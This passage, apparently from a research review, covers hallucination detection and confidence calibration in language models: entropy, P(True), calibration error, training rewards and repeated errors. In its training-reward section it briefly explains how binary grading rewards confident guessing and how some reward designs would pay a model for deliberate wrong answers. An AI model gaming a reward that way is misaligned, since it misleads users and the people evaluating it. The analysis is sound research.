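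In the older statistical work, the randomness comes from retraining a model on different data. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, kept the model fixed and sampled it repeatedly, usually at least 30 times per question. They measured the share of total error that comes from variance, which would be 0.33 for the three capitals. For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, this share rose as the models reasoned for longer. Among Qwen3 models tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, larger models had a smaller variance share on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

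If this pattern holds more widely, spread scores should catch a larger share of the errors on long, difficult problems and a smaller share of the few errors that a large model still makes on easy ones. However, on the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt from sample to sample, which adds variance that a developer resampling a single prompt wouldn't see.

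### Whether more models would help

Training several models and checking whether they disagree can reveal mistakes that vary between training runs, but not mistakes that every run makes. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, make this point for machine learning in general. They separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Epistemic uncertainty should include both the bias and the variance of what the model has learned, but the usual estimates leave out the bias because they are computed without access to the truth.

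Their demonstration uses an ensemble of small neural networks fitted to a curve that wiggles sharply on the left, where the data contain almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the noise is large. Because of how they were trained, the networks all missed the wiggles in much the same way, so their predictions agreed and the estimated epistemic uncertainty on the left stayed low. The misfit was counted as aleatoric uncertainty instead, so the ensemble overestimated the noise where the data were cleanest. Language models from different developers also learn from overlapping text, so their agreement could likewise hide shared errors.

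*Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts the central point and proves a version of it for second-order models, which predict a distribution over possible probabilities rather than a single set of them. If such a model is calibrated in its epistemic uncertainty, its spread can't encode bias. The paper disagrees with Jiménez and colleagues about the consequences. They hold that bias prevents anyone from estimating epistemic uncertainty globally, whereas *Can we trust our models?* holds that calibrated second-order models can still be trusted locally. The two positions are compatible in practice because establishing that a model is calibrated requires comparing its predictions with known outcomes, and trust in the model then no longer rests on spread alone.

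### Whether P(True) escapes the argument

P(True) comes from a second judgement by the model, not from its answer probabilities. It could therefore distinguish the Canada question from the Australia question where entropy can't, for instance by giving Ottawa 0.9 and Sydney only 0.3.

The relabelling argument still applies in a weaker form, because P(True) depends only on the question, the proposed answer and the network, none of which change when the facts do. Using P(True) to detect errors therefore requires a separate assumption that the model assigns a higher P(True) to true answers than to false ones, including false answers it generated itself.

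Kalai and colleagues proved that producing valid statements is harder than recognising them, which gives some theoretical support for self-checking. Roughly, a base model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which it misjudges whether a statement is valid, so a model that is wrong 40% of the time should misjudge at most about 20% of statements. However, the theorem is about a different test. Half of the statements in it are valid and half are errors picked uniformly at random, which are easier to reject than the errors the model is likely to make. The test also counts a statement as valid whenever the model's own probability for it is above a low threshold. Sydney, at 0.9, therefore counts as valid, as does every error that the model repeats across samples.

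Whether rechecking an answer helps probably depends on why the answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spells the word out letter by letter, reliably counts them correctly. A slower check can find this kind of mistake, but it is less likely to find a falsehood the model learned in training.

### The claim that uncertainty scores are clustering

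Chen and colleagues argue that the mainstream uncertainty scores are a form of clustering, and they draw on a known limit of that technique. Clustering is unsupervised, meaning that it sorts unlabelled items, and measuring how tight or well separated the groups are cannot show that they are meaningful.

The description fits graph-based scores very well. These start from a table W of the similarities between every pair of sampled answers, and a second table D that holds the row totals of W. The method then computes

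L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix, and adds up max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of L. If every similarity is either 1 (same meaning) or 0 (different meaning), the result is simply the number of groups. Canada and Australia both score 2, and Tanzania scores 3. With intermediate similarities, the score becomes a continuous estimate of the number of meanings.

Chen and colleagues exempt token-level entropy, ensembles of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on graded answers from the thesis. But the first two don't check answers against the truth either. The relabelling argument applies to token entropy as much as to semantic entropy, and the models in an ensemble can share a bias. The criticism therefore applies to unsupervised methods, of which clustering is one common kind.

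This matters most for P(True), where the clustering account is weak. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism differs, since P(True) doesn't compare several answers. They propose that it measures how close an answer is to the centre of a high-confidence region in the model's internal states. Their evidence is the separation between states with high and low P(True) in a single plot, for one model and one set of questions.

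A model that judged truth perfectly could produce the same plot, so the plot can't distinguish a judgement about correctness from a measure of closeness to the model's own beliefs. A better test would be to check whether, among answers on which the samples agree equally, P(True) is lower for the wrong ones. The account would also count against a classifier trained on graded answers, which Chen and colleagues recommend, because such a classifier divides internal states into regions too.

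Chen and colleagues answer five objections, two of them serious. One is that uncertainty is supposed to describe what a model believes. If a model has learned from bad data that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an accurate measure of its uncertainty should show high confidence, and the fault lies with the model. They reply that in deployment a score's value depends on whether it separates right answers from wrong ones. They add that researchers already test these scores with AUROC against graded answers, and so treat them as measures of truth.

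The objection is a valid defence of using entropy to measure what a model believes, but not of using it to detect hallucinations. Anyone who proposes entropy as a hallucination detector has accepted the standard that Chen and colleagues apply.

The other serious objection is that consistency is a good enough proxy because agreement scores reach high AUROC values on standard tests. Chen and colleagues reply that easy cases dominate these averages. The proxy fails on confident falsehoods, which may be the errors that do harm in fields such as medicine or law. They are right about the averages but too quick to call a filter that stops most errors "inadequate". A filter that stops 70% of errors is worth having if people don't treat the remaining answers as verified. How good the proxy is depends on how many errors a model repeats, which can't be determined from the formula alone.

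They propose replacing AUROC with a count of the errors a detector catches when it is allowed very few false alarms, for instance fewer than one per thousand correct answers. This test is demanding, but like AUROC it pools all the errors, so a detector could do well while missing every repeated one. Reporting the catch rate on repeated errors separately would address their concern more directly.

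A second proposal, conformal prediction, uses questions whose answers have been checked for correctness to set a threshold. It then returns every candidate answer at or above that threshold, so that the list contains the correct answer a chosen share of the time. Suppose a developer wants the lists to include the right answer for all three capitals. The threshold has to fall to 0.1 to include Canberra, but that also adds Toronto, Dar es Salaam and Arusha, so one confident error makes every list longer. Comparing list lengths at the same success rate therefore penalises a score for confident errors, though the guarantee holds only on average over questions and doesn't identify which answer is wrong.

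### Which errors training should produce

Theories of why models hallucinate help predict when the proxy will work. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked whether a base model trained only on true text could avoid falsehoods. They considered arbitrary facts that no one could work out from a rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

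1. Find the share of facts in the training text that appear exactly once. By a result that goes back to Alan Turing, this is close to the share of facts in new text that the training text never mentioned.
2. A calibrated model has to give about that much probability to statements it has never seen.
3. Most plausible statements of this kind are false, and nothing in the training text marks out the true ones. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

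"Calibrated" has a special meaning here. If a model generates certain pieces of information with probability z each, those pieces should on average make up a share z of natural text. The comparison is with how often people write something, and accuracy doesn't enter into it. With n training documents, the simplest form of the result is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

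for at least 99% of training sets. Suppose a calibrated model learns from a million documents, 20% of the facts appear once, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The bound is 0.2 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so at least 19% of the facts it generates are false.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that all the training text is true, that the model writes without a prompt, and that all unseen statements are about equally likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues later extended it to prompts and to models that can say "I don't know". Neither version implies that hallucination is inevitable. The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic or other facts that follow rules, or to facts that appear many times in training. A model can also avoid errors entirely by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers from a database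 and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

The falsehoods this theorem describes are good targets for an uncertainty-based detector. If someone's birthday never appears in the training data, the model has no basis for favoring one date, so it should spread its probability over the whole year. The entropy of 365 equally likely dates is 5.90 nats, and repeated samples will rarely agree. Kalai and Vempala note that their result is consistent with work showing that a model's probabilities can reveal its hallucinations.

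Repeated errors must have another cause. One that Kalai and colleagues list is "garbage in, garbage out", in which the model reproduces mistakes from its training text. If 90% of the training passages that name Australia's capital gave it as Sydney, a perfectly calibrated base model would answer Sydney 90% of the time. The low entropy of its answers would accurately reflect the training text. A model can also repeat an error because it is poor at the task, as with the letter count.

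Post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit at all for "I don't know". (The argument also supplied the title of their 2026 article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.)

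They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. The expected score from answering is then 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points for a model that is 95% confident, and 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points for one that is 60% confident. Answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

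Right-or-wrong grading can also reduce the spread of a model's answers. Suppose a model's beliefs about three answers are 40%, 30% and 30%, and that these are accurate. If it samples answers in those proportions, it will be right 34% of the time on average (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 40% of the time. Training that rewards accuracy alone therefore favours the second policy, which lowers the entropy from 1.09 nats to 0 while the model is still wrong 60% of the time. Errors that varied between samples can become the same error repeated, without the model learning anything false. How far real post-training has this effect needs to be measured, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that spread means the same thing before and after post-training.

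In response to people who expect larger models to solve the problem, Chen and colleagues argue that training on human preferences encourages an authoritative tone whether or not the content is accurate.

### A hallucination rate without grading

*Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes a method that estimates a "posterior hallucination rate" without checking whether the answer it assesses is correct. The method applies to in-context learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples of a task, such as news snippets labelled "Sports" or "Business", followed by a new case. It calculates the rate in five steps.

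1. The model continues the list of examples by inventing more cases and labels.
2. With this longer list in the prompt, the model answers the new case many times. The software records how probable each answer was and sets a cut-off at a chosen low fraction of them, called ε.
3. The model answers the same case many times with only the original examples in the prompt.
4. The software counts how many of these answers fall below the cut-off when the longer list is in the prompt.
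5. It repeats the process with other invented lists and averages the results.

If the model's predictions strongly favor one task, the invented examples barely change them and the rate is low. If several tasks remain plausible under the model, different invented lists suggest different tasks, and some of its original answers become unlikely. The method therefore measures how stable the model's answers are when it is given examples it generated itself. By the definitions used here, it is an uncertainty-based score, although the worked examples in the prompt have correct labels.

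Inferring error from stability requires two assumptions that Jesson and colleagues call strong. The first is that the examples behave like independent draws from one underlying task, so that their order carries no information. The second is that the model's predictions faithfully estimate the real distribution of answers, which is a formal version of the assumption that the relabelling argument exposes.

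They first tested the method on artificial regression problems with a known true rate. The estimate followed that rate closely but tended to be too low, especially with many examples in the prompt. They then ran Llama-2-7B on six language tasks. The estimate tracked the error rate when the model judged sentiment, told subjective from objective sentences, and sorted news. It diverged on a set of medical question pairs and on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The model did little better than guessing on these last three tasks, so its predictions were a poor estimate of the right answers and the second assumption failed.

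The match with the error rate also depended on ε. Jesson and colleagues used 0.05 when they compared the estimate with another model-based rate, but 0.75 when they compared it with actual errors. At 0.75, all but very probable answers counted as hallucinations. The researchers found that values above 0.5 worked as long as the model could do the task better than chance, but a user cannot check this condition without graded answers.

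### What labelled errors add

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask what a detector could learn from outside information. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it, and one of these, K, is the real world. G is the set of statements the model can produce, and the model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether any given statement belongs to G or to any of the listed worlds. After each true statement, it outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is correct.

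They proved that a detector which sees only true statements can succeed exactly when it could also work out which world is real. Results from the 1960s to 1980s, by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin, show that few collections of worlds allow this. To see the difficulty, number all statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose that either all of them are true, or only the first few are, with the cut-off unknown. A model that can produce every statement is faultless in the first case and hallucinates in every other. However many true statements the detector has seen, they fit both the first world and one with a cut-off just beyond them, so no stopping point is safe. (The paper's own illustration, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, doesn't work. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the right world.)

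Detection becomes possible for every countable collection of worlds if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. The detector can simply report no hallucination until it receives a statement that is labelled false and that the model can produce, and report hallucination from then on. If the model can produce a false statement, that statement will eventually appear in the labelled list.

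Karbasi and colleagues read this as theoretical support for training on expert feedback. The result shows that labelled errors carry information that true examples can't replace, but its assumptions limit what it implies for a working detector. It assumes that every statement is plainly true or false, the labels contain no mistakes, there are no prompts, and time and computing power are unlimited. The labelled list eventually includes every possible statement, so the detector never has to generalise from labelled statements to new ones, as a predictor such as HalluciBot must. The detector also classifies the model as a whole, not individual answers. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector would need, and whether the result holds when some labels are wrong.

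## Calibration studies: how closely confidence matches accuracy

To test whether a model is right more often when its confidence is higher, researchers grade its answers against a key and record a confidence for each one. This confidence may be a token probability, the share of samples that agree, P(True) or a stated percentage. Researchers then group the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence.

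As a formula, expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 78%, so subtracting one from the other would show no error at all. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report that difference as well, under the name overconfidence, because ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low.

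The results depend on how researchers treat answers that don't fit the format. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) counts a refusal on a four-choice question as a random guess at 25% confidence, because dropping refusals would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. Michael and colleagues dropped answers they couldn't parse and 54 in which the model hedged, and kept only the questions that every model had answered. These exclusions cut one set of logic problems from 230 to 86. If the excluded problems were harder than the rest, the published accuracy on that set is too high.

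### Multiple-choice questions and P(True)

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, asked whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found much better calibration in larger models. They tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and used the probability of each option's letter as the confidence. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. This was true even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions.

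The multiple-choice format helped a great deal, because the right answer was already listed and the model only had to weigh it against a few alternatives. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Open questions come with no list of options, so the TruthfulQA result is weak evidence that a model would doubt a misconception it had produced itself.

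P(True) is a better test of that, because the model judges its own answer to an open question. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, Kadavath and colleagues found P(True) reasonably well calibrated on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. But models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models, so better models may make mistakes that are harder to recognise.

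### Why agreement can match accuracy

The strongest evidence for trusting agreement among samples comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They asked each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, grouped the answers by meaning, took the largest group's share as the model's confidence, and checked whether that group's answer was right. Their more than 650 experiments covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, meaning that when 70% of the samples agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

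Nobody trains base models to do this, so Nakkiran and colleagues looked for an explanation in ordinary pretraining. Pretraining lowers a model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the text it learns from. Suppose that on some group of questions, a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every wording of the favourite by 6/7 and the probability of everything else by 4/3. The average loss would change by

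−0.6 log(6/7) − 0.4 log(4/3) = 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023 nats per question

Pretraining should find an improvement this simple. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated by meaning exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They have only partial proofs that pretraining finds these adjustments.

To make such an adjustment, the model has to represent, before it writes the first word, how likely its answer is to have each possible meaning. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would divide among meanings. On school maths problems, calibration was better where the add-on predicted well.

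This test predicts calibration without an answer key, but its theory assumes that the test questions and their correct answers resemble the training text, so it need not contradict the relabelling argument. Nakkiran and colleagues note that TruthfulQA, with its common misconceptions, does not meet this condition, so their result may not hold there.

Suppose a calibrated model is asked a question with two possible answers and gives its more frequent answer with probability m. That answer is then right with probability m, so the expected error rate is m(1 − m) + (1 − m)m = 2m(1 − m), which is also the chance that two samples disagree. A developer could therefore estimate the average error rate over many questions by counting disagreements, without grading any answers.

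The property holds only on average. Suppose a calibrated model gives its most common answer 90% of the time on each of ten questions. Nine could be like the question about Canada's capital, with an error rate of 0.1, and one like the question about Australia's, with an error rate of 0.9. The average error rate is 0.18, which is exactly the chance that two samples differ on any one of the ten questions. Agreement therefore predicts the error rate for the group but doesn't identify which question the model usually gets wrong.

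### What post-training and reasoning change

Most people use models that have been through post-training, which often worsens this calibration. GPT-4 was an early example. Nakkiran and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 results as evidence that base models' token probabilities are calibrated, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites the same results as evidence that reinforcement learning worsens calibration.

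GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on some tasks. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, the answer was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right 55% of the time. The same confidence threshold can therefore accept answers with a 7% error rate from one model and a 45% error rate from another.

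Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to find which part of post-training harms calibration. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained with direct preference optimisation (which uses pairs of better and worse answers), was significantly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, and preference training doesn't. Across their experiments, post-trained models were typically overconfident.

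Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 99% to 86%. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that changing the temperature can't correct.

Step-by-step reasoning also stops confidence from matching accuracy, making models underconfident in some cases and overconfident in others. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident when they reasoned through maths problems. On school maths, the most common answer was almost always right even when many samples disagreed with it, so a detector based on agreement would raise false alarms but miss few errors. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on school maths but overconfident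 on a set of mostly competition-level problems.

Reasoning also makes token probabilities harder to interpret. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", its probability for C mainly reflects that statement and can be close to 1 even when the reasoning was doubtful.

### Asking the same question a hundred times

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ran a larger version of the sampling test on post-trained models in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They asked each SimpleQA question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and graded the most frequent answer. Accuracy rose with the answer's frequency for every model they tested. Accuracy and frequency were roughly equal for o1-preview, a reasoning model, while GPT-4o and the smaller models were less well calibrated. Post-training therefore doesn't always destroy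 the match between frequency and accuracy.

The way OpenAI chose questions for SimpleQA probably makes some of its models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions. OpenAI kept a question only if at least one of four answers, mostly from versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This removed many questions that GPT-4 reliably gets right but none that it reliably gets wrong. As an extreme case, suppose a model always repeats its answer and is right on 90 of 100 questions. If all four answers came from that model, the filter would remove those 90 questions and leave ten on which the model is perfectly consistent and always wrong. The real effect is smaller because the four answers usually came from different versions.

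A more recent test with fewer samples shows that a model can be well calibrated even when its agreement across samples is useless for detecting errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) drew five answers to each of 77 questions from an official law school admission test. GPT-5 was right on 75 questions and gave the same answer all five times on 75. The study reports that the few errors made by frontier models recurred in all five samples. If both of GPT-5's errors did, then 73 of its 75 unanimous answers were right, so answers with 100% agreement were 97% accurate. But the AUROC of agreement would be only about 0.49, because the two wrong answers would tie with 73 right ones and rank above the other two.

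### Stated confidence compared with sampling

Models' stated confidence tends to be too high. Wei and colleagues found that accuracy on SimpleQA was well below the confidence percentages the models stated. In a preregistered study of 11 models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, Michael and colleagues found that average stated confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%.

The gap was larger in a newer test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the model gave 123 answers confidence scores from 90 to 100, averaging 98.5. Only 83% were right, so a confidence threshold of 90 would let 21 errors through. Anthropic's Fable 5 divided its answers more clearly among confidence levels. The confidence that small models state can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports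 that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The entropy of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better.

Even so, stated confidence is not always the worse measure. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) popularised its use for models trained with human feedback because it could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, although Claude-1 stated its confidence less accurately than the GPT models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three signals from GPT-4.1 mini on the same 50 graduate-level science questions. Self-consistency had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31, stated confidence 0.21 and P(True) 0.19. But stated confidence did best when the researchers measured how many errors remained as the model withheld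 more of its doubtful answers. With only 50 questions, none of these differences is reliable.

Whether token probability or stated confidence appears better calibrated can depend on how the token probability is measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* held each answer, its grade and its stated confidence fixed, and varied how the researchers obtained the token probability. Across five open models and four question sets, the better-calibrated signal changed in eight settings. When a paper finds one signal better calibrated, the result may therefore be due to its prompt.

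Calibration also depends on difficulty. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, in which a model is given a person's sex and an age they have reached, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within a given number of years. Official life tables supply the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the true chance did. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and it also occurs in people.

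The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Other work suggests that more reasoning makes calibration worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a study by Lacombe and colleagues in which confidence stayed high while accuracy fell sharply as reasoning budgets grew, and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning can raise small models' confidence faster than their accuracy. These findings are compatible because the budget experiments change how long a model reasons, while Michael and colleagues compared different models. Some of their chat models were also older or smaller.

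### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model expresses. Damani and colleagues added a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

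R = c − (q − c)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence receives a reward of 0.99, a wrong one at 90% receives −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% receives −0.01. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. That maximum is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

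Some similar rewards could encourage deliberate errors. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could earn the maximum of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Combining the point for accuracy with a logarithmic penalty has a similar flaw, because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

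The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the paragraphs removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Source of confidence | ECE, familiar task | AUROC, familiar task | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
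| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| After ordinary training, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| After ordinary training, token probability of the answer | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| After training with the Brier penalty, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on the familiar task was only slightly lower with the penalty (62.1%) than without it (63.0%). Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

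On the familiar task, token probability had twelve times the expected calibration error (ECE) of the new stated confidence but a slightly higher AUROC. Choosing a detector by ECE would therefore have meant picking the one slightly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar tasks, the new training did better on both measures, but stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

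*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports a similar drop-off with a different method, a supervised training stage called CalibSFT. With stated confidence averaged over the samples that agreed on the most common answer, CalibSFT cut the ECE from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar tasks and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones.

Newer methods refine the target that a model's confidence should match. *CALIBER* (2026) has the model state its confidence twice. Before the model reasons, its confidence should match the share of its attempts at the question that succeed, which is one minus its error rate on that question. After it reasons, its confidence should reflect whether the particular answer is right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

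All of these rewards depend on graded answers, so stated confidence after such training is better classed as an outcome-based score, even though the model still reports it. The improvement is evidence that grading helps, but it doesn't show that the stated confidence of a model without this training can be trusted.

### What recalibration can do

Recalibration adjusts the confidence scores without changing the model. Suppose a detector gives 100 answers a confidence of 90%, but grading similar answers shows that only 60% are right. Relabelling the 100 answers as 60% makes their average confidence match their likely accuracy. A developer who shows only answers above 80% will now withhold all 100. This blocks about 40 errors but also about 60 correct answers, because the new label doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

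A strictly increasing rescaling can't change the AUROC, but some common methods don't quite meet that condition. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sorts graded answers into bins by uncertainty and assigns each bin its average quality. If the answers in a lower-uncertainty bin are worse on average than those in a higher-uncertainty bin, the method reverses the order of the two bins, and the detector may get better or worse.

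Temperature scaling is another partial exception. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a temperature on 1,000 four-choice questions and describes the method as preserving the order of confidence values. This always holds with two options but can fail with four. Suppose a model divides its probability 50%, 48%, 1% and 1% on one question, and 52%, 16%, 16% and 16% on another. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities of its top answers become 44% and 38%, which reverses their order. The reversal comes from how the model spread its remaining probability, not from new information about which answer is right.

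Some detectors are called "calibrated" in a different sense. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose a Calibrated Entropy Score. They collect the token entropies of answers that a judge has marked as free of hallucination, and let F(x) be the share of those entropies at or below x. The score for a new answer is √(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)). If 80% of the reference entropies are at or below the answer's mean and 99% at or below its maximum, the score is √(0.80 × 0.99) = 0.89. This score means the answer's entropies are unusually high, not that the answer has an 89% chance of being false.

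This method uses grades only to set the scale of a score that still rises with entropy. Villani and colleagues report that a version built without grades performs about as well, which suggests that the graded answers add little to the ranking.

### What a good average can hide

A model can be perfectly calibrated on average and still be highly confident while getting most questions on one topic wrong. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, of which 900 are about common subjects and 100 are about rare drug interactions. If 96% of the first group and 36% of the second are right, then 864 + 36 = 900 answers are right, so accuracy is 90% and the calibration error is zero. Recalibrating on the full set would therefore leave the model's confidence on drug interactions at 90%.

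Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on logic problems and when judging whether supplied answers were hallucinated, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. Even within LifeEval, GPT-4o's confidence was about 5 points too high on average, but its overconfidence rose by roughly 6 points for every 10-point increase in difficulty.

Researchers can look for such topics by grading answers and calculating calibration separately for each topic, but narrow topics supply few answers. With 20 graded answers at 90% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, so only a large failure would stand out. Researchers also have to think of the topic in advance, because the confidence scores won't identify it. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes a recalibration method for post-trained models, warns that better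 calibration may lead people to trust answers that are still wrong.

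## Controlled experiments on wrong answers that a model repeats

Calibration studies average over all kinds of errors, so they can't show how well a detector detects the errors a model repeats. Some researchers have separated repeated errors from scattered ones to test detectors on each. Others have deliberately made models produce confident errors to learn what causes them.

### The same wrong answer fifteen times

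Tan and colleagues collected wrong greedy answers to questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. They counted an answer as a repeated error if all fifteen random samples meant the same thing, and as a scattered error if any differed. Llama-3.1-70B graded the answers, and a manual check of 300 grades found one mistake.

For each model, the researchers built two test sets. One combined right answers with repeated errors, and the other combined right answers with the same number of scattered errors. They ran four types of detector on both sets: average token log-probability, P(True), semantic entropy and a probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. It is an outcome-based detector because it learns from graded answers. The researchers tested each probe on the question set it had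 learned from and on the other one.

The table gives the average AUROC over the two question sets and four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral).

| Detector | Scattered errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
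| Probe, tested on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on scattered errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated ones. Part of this drop follows from the definitions, because repeated errors are those with no disagreement among samples for semantic entropy to detect. The definitions also raise its scores on scattered errors, since each of those has at least one sample that disagrees with the others.

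The sorting isn't independent of token probability either, since it tends to put high-probability errors in the repeated group. For example, a one-token answer with a single rival must have a probability of about 82% at a temperature of 1 to have an even chance of appearing in all fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5.

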